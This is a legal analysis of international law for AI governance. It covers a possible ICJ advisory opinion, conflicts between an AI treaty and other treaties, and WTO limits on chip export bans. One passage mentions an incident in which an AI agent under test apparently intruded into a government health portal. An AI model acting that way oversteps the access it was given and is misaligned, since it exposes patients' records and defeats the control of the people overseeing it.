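An opinion would give national courts a standard for judging a government's conduct. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the UN General Assembly's resolution endorsing the Court's climate opinion will be a reference point for future climate litigation. An AI opinion would help least in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that even a binding judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts,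 so a non-binding opinion would carry still less weight.

### What could go wrong

The Court might give a restrictive answer, for example that the duty to prevent harm concerns only the physical environment, or that states have not yet accepted any rule about AI. Lawyers can now reasonably argue that the duty covers AI, but such an opinion would make that argument very difficult for a generation. A government resisting a treaty could also say that the world's highest court saw no legal problem with its policy.

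The science would be much harder for the judges than it was in the climate case, where the participants agreed that the UN climate panel's reports were the best available science. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI only recently, and scientists still disagree about whether AI threatens human existence. The judges could avoid having to settle that disagreement by saying what a state must do when there are plausible signs of a catastrophic risk, and leaving it to others to show that such signs exist.

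AI also changes a lot in twenty-eight months. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the Assembly made its climate request. In the week the Court gave its opinion, Google DeepMind announced that one of its models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The Court can work faster than this. It took seven months to answer a 2003 request about the wall Israel was building in the West Bank. ICJ's *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion* (2024) records that in December 2024 the Assembly asked about Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations in the Palestinian territories, "on a priority basis and with the utmost urgency". The Court answered in ten months. Extensions requested by participants accounted for nearly seven months of the climate timetable. The sponsors of an AI request should ask for urgency and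 then meet their own deadlines. An opinion about general duties would also stay useful for longer than one about particular models, just as lawyers still rely on *Corfu Channel* from 1949.

The leading AI states might ignore an advisory opinion on AI. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN. The United States also resisted the Court's climate opinion. Island Times' *UN votes to support action on climate change despite U.S. opposition* (2026) reports that American diplomats tried to have the May 2026 UN resolution on that opinion withdrawn. When that failed, the United States voted against it along with Russia, Saudi Arabia and five other states, not including China, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate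 Change*.

Even the states that voted for the resolution did not agree on a way to check who is complying. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) criticises the resolution because its follow-up mechanism may not assess compliance or determine responsibility.

Requesting an advisory opinion seems worthwhile if the sponsors treat it as preparation for a treaty. It would take little effort compared with treaty talks, and it would make governments state their legal positions. But postponing treaty negotiations until the Court had answered would be reckless, since no opinion could stop a dangerous training run in the meantime.

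### Other courts that could give an opinion

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is easier to approach than the International Court of Justice. *Three Goals of States as They Seek Advisory Opinions from ITLOS* explains that Article 138 of the tribunal's rules allows an international agreement to empower a body to request opinions. In 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu did this by signing an agreement that created a commission of small island states. The commission asked the tribunal about climate change in December 2022 and received its opinion in May 2024, more than a year before the Court gave its own. But the agreement has to relate to the purposes of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so the tribunal might accept a question about AI-controlled ships but not one about training AI models in Texas.

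The law of the sea offers drafters a useful example. The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas lets the conference of its parties, which first meets on 11 January 2027, ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for advisory opinions. EJIL: Talk!'s *On a Matter or Involving It?* (2026) examines how far the conference's questions may touch on the work of other international bodies. An AI treaty could give its own conference a similar power. The parties could then get an answer about a new kind of AI model without amending the treaty or persuading the General Assembly to ask.

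Among the regional human-rights courts, the Inter-American Court is the most promising, because a single government can request an advisory opinion. The court's *Función Consultiva* records that in November 2022 Mexico asked about the effects of private arms companies on human rights. A question about AI companies would be quite similar, since both concern a government's duties over private firms with dangerous products. The European Court is a poor choice, since its advisory powers mostly serve national supreme courts with a case already before them.

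The Inter-American Court can also take years to answer. Chile and Colombia asked it about climate change in January 2023 and received its opinion in July 2025. Its opinion on AI would have little influence on the US government, but it might influence the International Court of Justice (ICJ). *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud, 2026) finds that the ICJ tried to keep its climate opinion consistent with those of the other two courts. Mexico or Chile could therefore ask the Inter-American Court about AI while a larger coalition was still seeking votes in the UN General Assembly.

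## Which rule wins when an AI treaty and another treaty conflict?

A new AI treaty would operate beside the treaties its parties had already joined. International law doesn't rank treaties, except that the UN Charter and peremptory norms (the few rules that no treaty can override) take priority. For other conflicts, lawyers use general rules to reconcile the treaties or choose between them. These rules work fairly well when the same states have joined both treaties, but badly when their parties differ. Ian Sinclair, a leading commentator on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, called the subject "a particularly obscure aspect of the law of treaties".

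### What counts as a conflict

On a narrow definition, two treaties conflict only if a state cannot comply with both. Suppose an AI treaty requires a government to show inspectors a company's training records, and an older treaty requires it to keep those records secret. The government will break one of the treaties whatever it does.

On a broad definition, two treaties also conflict if one permits what the other forbids. Suppose an older treaty gives every party a right to train AI models for peaceful research, and the AI treaty caps training. A government can comply with both by not using its right, so on the narrow definition there is no conflict and the cap applies. The narrow definition therefore favours prohibitions, which would help an AI treaty made up largely of them, but states could lose rights they had bargained for without anyone deciding that they should. The International Law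 Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) describes a conflict as two applicable rules that "point to incompatible decisions", which seems wide enough to include permissions.

However, a treaty doesn't permit an activity just by leaving it out of its scope. The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) excludes national defence but doesn't give anyone a right to build military AI, so a later ban on some military AI would not conflict with it under either definition.

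### Reading the two treaties together

Judges prefer to interpret treaties so that they don't conflict, if they can. Under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, they must take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". The Commission calls the aim harmonisation, meaning that several rules on one issue should, as far as possible, be interpreted as a single set of compatible obligations. If the secrecy treaty allowed disclosure for public safety, a court could interpret that exception to cover AI inspections, and the government could obey both treaties.

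The International Court of Justice used Article 31(3)(c) in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003). The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms and defended the attacks under a security exception in a 1955 friendship treaty. The Court interpreted the exception in light of the general law on the use of force and found that it did not cover the attacks.

This method has two limits. Judges can't use it to interpret "shall not disclose" as "shall disclose", and the meaning of "the parties" is unclear. In *EC–Biotech*, the trade dispute about genetically modified crops, the panel took the phrase to mean every party to the treaty being interpreted. On that view, an AI treaty with forty members could not affect the meaning of a treaty with a hundred and sixty, even in a dispute between two states that had joined both.

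Drafters can avoid some of this by including a conflict clause. Under Article 30(2) of the Vienna Convention, if a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, the other treaty prevails. But negotiators who disagree about priority sometimes write a clause that leaves the question open. The preamble of the 2000 Cartagena Protocol, on trade in genetically modified organisms, states that the protocol does not change parties' rights and duties under existing agreements. It also states that this does not make the protocol subordinate to other agreements, so each side got wording that supported its position.

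### Later treaties and more specific ones

If there is no conflict clause and all the parties to the earlier treaty have joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later one, under Article 30(3). If the parties meant the later treaty to replace the earlier one completely, or the two are too incompatible to apply together, Article 59 ends the earlier one. *Successive Treaties*, a handbook chapter for practitioners, advises reading the two articles together.

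Article 30 covers only treaties "relating to the same subject-matter". If lawyers read those words strictly, the article would not cover a conflict between an AI treaty and a treaty on data secrecy, because the two are about different subjects. In *Fragmentation of International Law*, the study behind the Commission's conclusions, Koskenniemi (2006) prefers to ask whether carrying out one treaty affects carrying out the other. This test is better because a rule about conflicts would be nearly useless if it didn't apply to most of them.

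Lawyers also use the principle of *lex specialis*, under which a more specific rule takes priority over a general one. The Commission justifies this by saying that a specific rule usually fits the circumstances better and often reflects more closely what states intended. The principle can apply between two treaties or between a treaty and custom.

An AI treaty would often be both later and more specific than the treaty it conflicts with, so both rules would favour it. A harder case would arise if some of its parties signed a digital-trade agreement five years later, with a chapter guaranteeing the free movement of AI models. The trade agreement would be the later treaty, but each would be specific on its own subject, the AI treaty on danger and the trade agreement on trade. The International Law Commission admits that no general rule determines whether the later or the more specific treaty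 should prevail, and leaves the choice to context. It lists reasons for not preferring the specific rule, including that doing so might frustrate the purpose of the general one. Because this gives a judge a lot of freedom, there is good reason to include a clause in the AI treaty stating which treaty prevails.

### When one state has joined only one of the treaties

Imagine that states A, B and C have a computing agreement that guarantees each country's companies access to the others' data centres for any civilian purpose. A and B later join an AI treaty that forbids them to let anyone use data centres on their territory for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. C does not join. A company from C then asks to use a data centre in A for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

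Article 30(4) divides the problem into pairs of states:

| Pair | Treaties they share | Which one governs | What A must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | The AI treaty, because it is later | Refuse the run |
| A and C | The computing agreement | The computing agreement | Allow the run |

A could refuse a company from B under the AI treaty. But this company comes from C, which never gave up its rights under the computing agreement, so A is obliged to C to give the company access and obliged to B to refuse it.

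The Vienna Convention has no rule for which duty A should break. Article 30(5) provides only that the rules on successive treaties do not affect a state's responsibility for concluding or applying a treaty that conflicts with what it owes another state. If A turns the company away, C can demand compensation and may take countermeasures. If A allows the run, it breaks the AI treaty, and B may be entitled to suspend that treaty under Article 60. In practice, A will choose the breach that harms it less, which may well be the breach of the AI treaty if C is a large trading partner.

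Nicaragua faced a similar conflict after it agreed by treaty in 1914 to give the United States rights to build a canal and a naval base. Costa Rica and El Salvador complained that this violated Nicaragua's earlier treaties with them, and the Central American Court of Justice agreed in 1916 and 1917. But the court couldn't declare the 1914 treaty void, because the United States had not accepted its jurisdiction. Nicaragua ignored the judgments, and the court closed in 1918.

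A could avoid the dilemma by persuading C to join the AI treaty or to accept an exception to the computing agreement. It could also leave the computing agreement before the AI treaty binds it, if the agreement allows withdrawal.

### The priority of the UN Charter

Only the UN Security Council could settle A's problem by force of law. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103, members' duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement.

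The leading example is the *Lockerbie* case. After the bombing of an American airliner over Scotland in 1988, the United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya said an aviation security treaty let it prosecute them at home, and asked the International Court of Justice for an interim order protecting that right. Three days after the hearings ended in March 1992, the UN Security Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the aviation treaty.

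The Council could do the same for AI. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a similar resolution ordered all states to refuse computing power for training runs above a limit, A would have to turn away C's company, and any complaint by C under the computing agreement would fail. The resolution would also bind C, even though C had never joined the AI treaty.

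Only the Charter and decisions made under it have this priority. An endorsement by the General Assembly or a recommendation from the Security Council would not give it to an AI treaty. For now, the United States would probably veto any binding Council decision on AI. Courts have also resisted the Council on human-rights grounds. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's highest court struck down an EU regulation that implemented UN sanctions, because the people listed had no fair chance to challenge the freezing of their assets. Governments enforcing a Council resolution against AI developers would probably face similar lawsuits.

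### The Council of Europe convention

The existing AI agreement most likely to overlap with a new treaty is the convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024 but has not entered into force. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three of the organisation's member states, and then at least three months must pass. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification in late October 2026. The EU had ratified it in May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Even if four more signatories had ratified in early December, the convention could not have entered into force before April 2027.

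Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States have signed the AI convention, and China has not. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat the AI convention's object and purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. France and Germany have not signed because the EU claims exclusive power over the subject. According to a recital published by EU Monitor, "only the Union should become a party". Eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the text. Schwab and colleagues point out that none was African and five were Latin American.

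The Council of Europe's AI convention requires its parties to ensure that the use and development of AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its requirements are much stricter for governments than for companies. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities, but for private developers it may take "other appropriate measures" instead. According to the convention's explanatory report, these can include voluntary measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

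A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not apply to national defence. It also does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The Medicare intrusion shows how uncertain the research exemption is. The convention probably applies to OpenAI's test, even though the exemption seems to cover internal tests, because an agent that gets into a government health portal could expose patients' records. Even then, Australia could not have relied on the convention in June 2026, because it was not in force. Australia helped negotiate the convention but has not signed it.

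A training cap would rarely conflict with a convention this general. If it did, the convention's conflict clause, Article 27, would be of little help. It lets parties keep applying agreements they have "already concluded" on the same matters, including trade agreements, as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose. An AI treaty signed in 2028 would fall outside the clause because it came later, so the parties to both would have to rely on the Vienna Convention's rules.

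### EU law, the UN and the US-China channel

EU law is more likely to cause problems for an AI treaty than the Council of Europe convention is. Under Article 27 of the convention, EU members apply EU rules among themselves but must fully apply the convention with other parties. They would probably ask for the same arrangement in a new treaty. If the treaty overlapped with the AI Act, the EU might also claim that its members could not join on their own. But the AI Act excludes military systems, and each member remains responsible for its own national security. A treaty covering the training of both civilian and military AI systems would therefore probably need both the EU and its members to join.

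The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI can't conflict with a treaty in the legal sense, because neither can impose duties. The General Assembly created the panel to assess evidence and the dialogue to let governments talk. The danger is that a treaty agency could duplicate the panel's work. If the agency had its own scientists and they disagreed with the panel about a model's risks, each government could cite whichever report it preferred.

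The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 are harder to classify. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but it does not affect any legal force an unwritten agreement has. Nothing public suggests that the two governments meant the channel to be legally binding. If they later promised to keep its messages confidential, that promise could conflict with an AI treaty requiring parties to report serious incidents to an agency.

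### Would the treaty replace customary duties?

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that the climate treaties and the customary duty to prevent harm apply side by side. Several large emitters had argued that the treaties were *lex specialis* and had displaced the duty. The Court rejected this because a specific rule displaces a general one only if the two are actually inconsistent or the states intended one to exclude the other, and it found neither.

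The same would probably be true of an AI treaty. A state that kept every training run below the cap could still break the no-harm principle by ignoring a smaller model that it knew was dangerous. The Commission similarly concluded in 2006 that general law normally remains valid alongside a special treaty, helps to interpret it and applies in full to anything the treaty doesn't cover.

The treaty would still affect what custom requires in practice. The Court thought that full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties. A non-party that doesn't cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with custom. If judges applied this to AI, a country outside the treaty would have to explain why its own safeguards were as good as the cap.

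The parties could agree to replace their customary duties to one another, as long as the agreement didn't conflict with a peremptory norm. They should think hard before doing so, because customary law would be the main protection against dangers the drafters failed to foresee.

### Several courts, one dispute

Even compatible treaties may send the same dispute to different courts. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had a 1993 treaty to conserve southern bluefin tuna. When Japan began an experimental fishing programme without the others' agreement, Australia and New Zealand sued under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has compulsory procedures for settling disputes. In 1999 the law of the sea tribunal ordered a temporary halt to experimental fishing that the three countries had not agreed on. A year later, an arbitral tribunal found that the dispute arose under both treaties but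 that it had no jurisdiction. The tuna treaty let the parties choose how to settle disputes and required everyone's consent before a case went to court. The arbitrators held, by four votes to one, that this excluded the Convention's compulsory procedures, and they cancelled the halt.

A weak dispute clause in one treaty can therefore take away a right to sue under another. The Council of Europe convention has such a clause, which tells parties to negotiate or use "any other peaceful means of their choice". But in 2015 the tribunal in the *South China Sea* case disagreed with the tuna decision and required a clearer statement before treating compulsory procedures as excluded. Drafters can't be sure which approach the next tribunal will follow.

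The *MOX Plant* dispute had the opposite problem, too many forums. Britain had approved a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from recycled plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution. In 2001 it began one arbitration under a convention on the north-east Atlantic, to obtain information about the plant, and another under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. It lost the first in 2003. The second tribunal suspended its work the same year, because EU law might govern the dispute. The European Commission then sued Ireland, and in 2006 the EU's highest court held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking another member state to an outside tribunal. Ireland dropped the second arbitration, and no tribunal decided whether the plant violated the law of the sea.

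An AI dispute could be split between two forums in the same way. An EU country that accused another of hiding a training run might have to go to the EU's court, while Japan would take the same complaint to the treaty's own body. The court and the treaty body could reach different conclusions about the same data centre.

The Commission left this problem out of its 2006 conclusions because it thought institutions should settle their own powers. But it distinguished a tribunal's jurisdiction from the law the tribunal applies, as IELP Blog's *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006) noted. A human-rights court that has no power to declare a breach of an AI treaty might still use the treaty to decide what precautions the right to life requires.

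### One regime or several?

International lawyers call the spread of specialised treaties and courts fragmentation, and they disagree about how bad it is. Some say it leads to conflicting judgments, uncertainty and governments choosing the court most likely to favour them. Others see a technical problem that existing rules can manage. The Commission was closer to the second view. It argued that trade law and environmental law have different aims because people want different things, and that a law that concealed this would be unacceptable.

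In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared a single central regime for AI with a set of separate bodies. They argued that a central regime would have more political weight, and that small countries could take part more easily if they didn't have to send diplomats to a dozen forums. But they also argued that central bodies are slow to create and hard to change, and that demanding rules tend to reduce membership. They thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies began to coordinate.

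Later work is mostly more pessimistic about a central body. Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi argued in 2024 that governments should strengthen the institutions they already have, because rivalry makes a powerful new one unlikely. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 Chatham House analysis concluding that meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only by building on existing institutions.

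These are strong arguments about what governments will accept, but whether a single regime is needed depends on the subject. Countries can have different rules on hiring software without undermining one another's. But if they set different caps on training, developers could move to whichever country had the loosest limit. A training cap therefore needs one threshold, one way of counting computation and one body to keep the records. Fragmentation would do much less harm in the rest of AI governance.

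### A model conflict clause

A treaty with a training cap could include a clause like this:

> 1\. Where the wording allows, the Parties shall interpret this Treaty and their other agreements so that they can comply with all of them.
>
> 2\. Nothing in this Treaty reduces a Party's obligations under the Charter of the United Nations, human-rights treaties or international humanitarian law.
>
> 3\. Subject to paragraph 2, between the Parties, the training limits and inspection duties in this Treaty prevail over any earlier or later agreement that requires or permits what they forbid, or forbids what they require.
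>
> 4\. This Treaty does not replace the Parties' obligations under customary international law.
>
> 5\. On joining, each Party shall publish a list of its agreements with non-parties that conflict with the training limits or inspection duties. If it cannot amend a listed agreement within twelve months, it shall withdraw as soon as that agreement allows. It shall not conclude new agreements of this kind.
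>
> 6\. A Party may bring a dispute about the training limits or inspection duties only before the Treaty's tribunal. Member States of the European Union may instead bring such disputes between themselves before the Union's courts, whose decisions do not bind other Parties.

The words "requires or permits" adopt the broad definition of conflict, so a party could not escape the cap by citing a right under another treaty. Only the limits and inspections have priority, because governments would be unlikely to accept a clause that put every administrative detail of an AI treaty above all their other agreements.

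The AI treaty would not take priority over human-rights treaties, so a government could use its engineers' privacy as a pretext for keeping inspectors out. The tribunal would have to decide whether the objection was genuine. Harmonisation, or reading the two treaties as compatible where possible, would help because most privacy rights already allow proportionate limits for public safety.

The sentence on custom states explicitly what the Court had to infer about the climate treaties. The exception for EU courts accommodates the *MOX Plant* ruling, because without the exception EU members might be unable to accept the tribunal.

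Paragraph 5 deals with state A's dilemma and is the part governments would like least, but it has precedents. EU members must take all appropriate steps to remove conflicts between EU law and treaties they made before joining. Each NATO member declares in Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty that none of its existing agreements conflicts with the treaty, and promises not to make any that do.

If all the parties later signed a treaty abolishing the cap, that treaty would prevail even if the clause gave the AI treaty priority over later agreements. The clause also could not take away C's rights under the computing agreement. If that agreement required a year's notice to leave, A would owe C's companies access for the whole year, so A should give notice well before it ratifies the AI treaty.

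## Can an AI treaty restrict trade with countries that stay outside it?

Most countries that stayed outside an AI treaty would have rights against its parties under trade law, mainly under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT, the World Trade Organization's treaty on trade in goods, restricts export bans and forbids discrimination between member countries. A treaty that cut non-parties off from AI chips would break both rules unless one of GATT's exceptions covered it. A carefully designed ban would have a reasonable chance of qualifying under the exception for protecting human life. The security exception, which governments usually cite for chip controls, fits a peacetime AI treaty less well.

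Article VI of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty lets parties sell AI chips and chip-making machines to one another but bans sales to non-parties. The drafters' notes, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explain that parties accept the risk of selling chips only where inspectors can monitor them, and that access to chips gives other states a reason to join. The ban would be hard to get around because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

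Suppose the United States, the European Union and Japan join this treaty and Brazil doesn't. A Brazilian company orders chips from Nvidia and a machine from ASML, and the American and European authorities forbid both sales. Brazil then complains to the WTO. Iran and North Korea couldn't complain, because they are not WTO members.

### The rules a chip ban would break

GATT Article XI forbids "prohibitions or restrictions" on exports, other than duties, taxes and similar charges. A ban on selling chips to Brazil would break this rule, and so, probably, would requiring a licence that officials usually refuse. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had broken Article XI by taking up to three months to license exports of semiconductors. In 1999 a WTO panel held that India's import licences were a restriction because officials had discretion to refuse them.

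The ban would also discriminate. Article I requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives to any country, including in its export rules. Article XIII forbids a member from banning exports to one member unless it similarly restricts exports of the same product to all other countries. The United States would be selling chips to Japan but refusing them to Brazil. Brazil wouldn't have to prove it had lost money, because WTO rules presume that a breach causes harm.

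In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) considers it a surprisingly close question whether export controls adopted for security reasons breach the agreement. No panel has ever decided whether they violate Article I or XI, and governments have used them since the late 1940s. He also suggests that "export licences" in Article XI may mean only licences that divide up a quota. That argument might help a government that licenses exports, but not one that bans them outright.

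The history is more useful to the defence, but ambiguous. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing export licences for goods bound for Eastern Europe. GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. They thought GATT's exceptions covered the American system, so they did not decide whether it broke Article I. Their reliance on the exceptions suggests that export controls were not obviously lawful without them.

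The United States could not defend the ban by saying that the AI treaty required it, because Brazil never joined that treaty and GATT still governs trade between the two countries. WTO guidance that Jaffe quotes takes the same approach to environmental treaties. A member that restricts trade because another treaty requires it must notify the WTO and identify a WTO provision that justifies the restriction.

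### Renting chips instead of buying them

The Brazilian company might not need its own chips if it could rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia. The draft treaty would allow this because inspectors would already be monitoring the data centre's chips. The drafters' notes add that parties could also bar non-parties from renting chips or using AI models online.

Cloud computing is a service, so it falls under a separate WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATS mainly protects foreign sellers of services rather than foreign buyers, and it has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT's Article XI. If American cloud companies had to turn Brazilian customers away, Brazil would therefore have a much weaker case than it has over the chips.

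Brazil's position would be stronger if the treaty barred Europeans from buying AI services from Brazilian companies. That would discriminate against Brazilian suppliers, which GATS generally forbids. It might also break the EU's market-access promises, but those apply only to the services the EU has listed. WTO members made their lists mostly in the 1990s and don't agree on how cloud computing fits into them.

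### The exception for protecting human life

GATT Article XX allows members to break the other rules for certain public purposes. Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". GATS has a similar exception.

To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel considers how important its aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim and how severely it restricts trade. The panel then asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The aim of the chip ban would be easy to defend. In the asbestos dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals from panels, called the protection of life "vital and important in the highest degree". It also ruled that governments may rely on a respected minority of scientists, which would help a government defend the ban.

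Brazil would have better arguments that the ban is ineffective or unnecessary. If Brazilian companies could easily buy similar chips from China, an American and European ban would achieve little. Brazil could also propose an alternative, such as being allowed to buy the chips if it lets inspectors visit the data centres. This argument would be strong if Brazil could otherwise get chips only by joining the treaty, but it would fail if the treaty already offered the alternative and Brazil had refused it.

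Kim writes in *Chip Security* that American subsidies for chip factories would probably not qualify under Article XX. But those subsidies are mainly meant to secure the supply of chips and bring manufacturing home. An AI treaty that also capped its own parties' training runs would have a stronger claim to be protecting human life.

Even a necessary measure fails under Article XX if a government applies it unfairly. The article's opening words rule out "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. Brazil lost a case on this point in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres because old tyres collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed, but it exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. The Appellate Body accepted that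 a ban could be necessary for health, but rejected the exemption because tyres from Uruguay pose the same health risk as tyres from Europe.

Parties to the AI treaty would also be exempting their treaty partners, but for a reason connected with safety. Inspectors can check what a Japanese data centre is doing but not what a Brazilian one is doing, so the same conditions don't prevail in the two countries, at least until Brazil lets inspectors in.

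### What the shrimp rulings require

The leading cases on fair treatment concern a United States ban on shrimp imports. Under a 1989 law, the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict trade to protect turtles, noting that the species concerned also swim in American waters. But the United States lost because of how it had applied its law. It required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules, even if a different method would have protected turtles just as well. It had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four complainants. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt but gave the complainants about four months.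 Governments whose applications failed got no hearing and no written reasons.

The United States then began accepting foreign programmes that were comparably effective, and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate an agreement but did not have to conclude one, since any country could otherwise have defeated the law by refusing to sign.

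These rulings bear on an AI treaty from the start of negotiations. If the United States and China wrote the text themselves and then presented it to other countries, Brazil could complain that it never had a real chance to negotiate, as Thailand did in the turtle dispute. That complaint would be weak if Brazil had been invited to the talks and had turned down the same offer Japan received. The treaty should also accept equivalent safeguards from a country that won't join, for example because its parliament refuses to ratify.

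The required connection with the country imposing the ban is easier to show for AI than it was for turtles, because a catastrophe that began in a Brazilian data centre could kill people in America and Europe.

### The security exception, clause by clause

GATT Article XXI is the security exception. Its main part, paragraph (b), lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in three kinds of circumstances. Paragraph (c) is a separate exception for duties under the UN Charter.

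Paragraph (b)(i) covers fissionable materials, such as uranium and plutonium, and the materials from which they are made. It can't be read to cover AI chips, but it shows that GATT's drafters were willing to exempt one exceptionally dangerous technology without requiring a war or crisis. WTO members could amend GATT to exempt AI chips too, although amendments are very hard to agree on.

Paragraph (b)(ii) covers trade in arms, and trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". AI chips have both civilian and military uses. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) considers this clause the right one for peacetime export controls, but outdated. It argues for a "purpose test", under which a government must prove that the goods are being traded for military use, not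 just that an army could use them.

A ban on selling chips to Brazil's defence ministry or its contractors would pass this test, but a ban on selling them to a Brazilian bank probably wouldn't. The United States could reply that any large cluster of AI chips adds to a country's military strength, much as it argued in 1949 about goods that contributed to "military potential". Czechoslovakia objected then that "practically everything" might count. It lost the vote, but its objection is still a good one. The clause also poorly suits an AI treaty whose parties mostly fear that a company will lose control of its own system.

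A panel might find the purpose test hard to apply, because paragraph (a) lets governments withhold information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests. Svetlicinii and Su warn that this could help governments disguise protectionist measures as security measures.

Paragraph (b)(iii) covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Nearly all the modern cases are about this clause.

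Paragraph (c) protects action that a member takes under its UN Charter obligations for peace and security. A binding Security Council decision, which overrides other treaties under Article 103 of the Charter, would fully justify a chip ban. The AI treaty alone would not, because its obligations do not come from the Charter. Resolution 1540, the Council's 2004 order on weapons of mass destruction, already requires export controls on related equipment. The resolution might support refusing to sell chips to someone who planned to use them to design a pathogen, but not banning sales to a whole country.

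### What counts as an emergency?

*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first case in which a panel interpreted the emergency clause. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that it alone could decide whether the exception applied. The United States agreed that a panel could not review the matter, even though this helped Russia against Ukraine.

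The panel disagreed and set out a three-part test. The panel decides objectively whether there is a war or other emergency. A government can largely decide for itself what its essential security interests are, as long as it does so in good faith. It can also decide what is necessary to protect them, but the measure must be at least plausibly connected to them. An emergency can include armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or general instability in or around a country, but ordinary political and economic disputes don't count. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met this standard.

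In 2020 a panel decided one case on the requirement of a plausible connection. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar, and a broadcaster was pirating a Qatari company's sports channels on a large scale. The panel accepted that there was an emergency that excused Saudi Arabia's measures preventing the company from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it didn't excuse Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute the pirates, because it couldn't see how that protected Saudi security.

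In December 2022 the United States, in Jaffe's words, "lost roundly" in two sets of disputes. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium because worldwide overproduction threatened American producers whose metal its armed forces needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and the panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that overproduction did not meet that standard. The United States had also required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China", after Beijing restricted the city's freedoms. The panel in that dispute looked for a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between members and found none, since the United States and Hong Kong were still cooperating in many areas.

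### Is dangerous AI an emergency in international relations?

Under these tests, a peacetime AI risk would probably not count as an emergency between the United States and Brazil. The danger might be much more serious than an oversupply of steel, but the clause concerns relations between states, and the two countries could disagree about AI and still be on friendly terms. The clause also covers only action taken *in time of* an emergency, and a treaty's parties would be acting before any disaster.

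The parties could argue that the panels have described emergencies too narrowly. The 1947 drafters had just lived through a war and couldn't have had runaway software in mind. If a government honestly believed that a training run abroad might kill its whole population within a year, it would be strange to call its relations with the host country normal. A panel might accept this argument for a particular run that a non-party refused to stop. By then the parties might be threatening to bomb the data centre, which the draft treaty allows as a last resort, and nobody would doubt there was a crisis.

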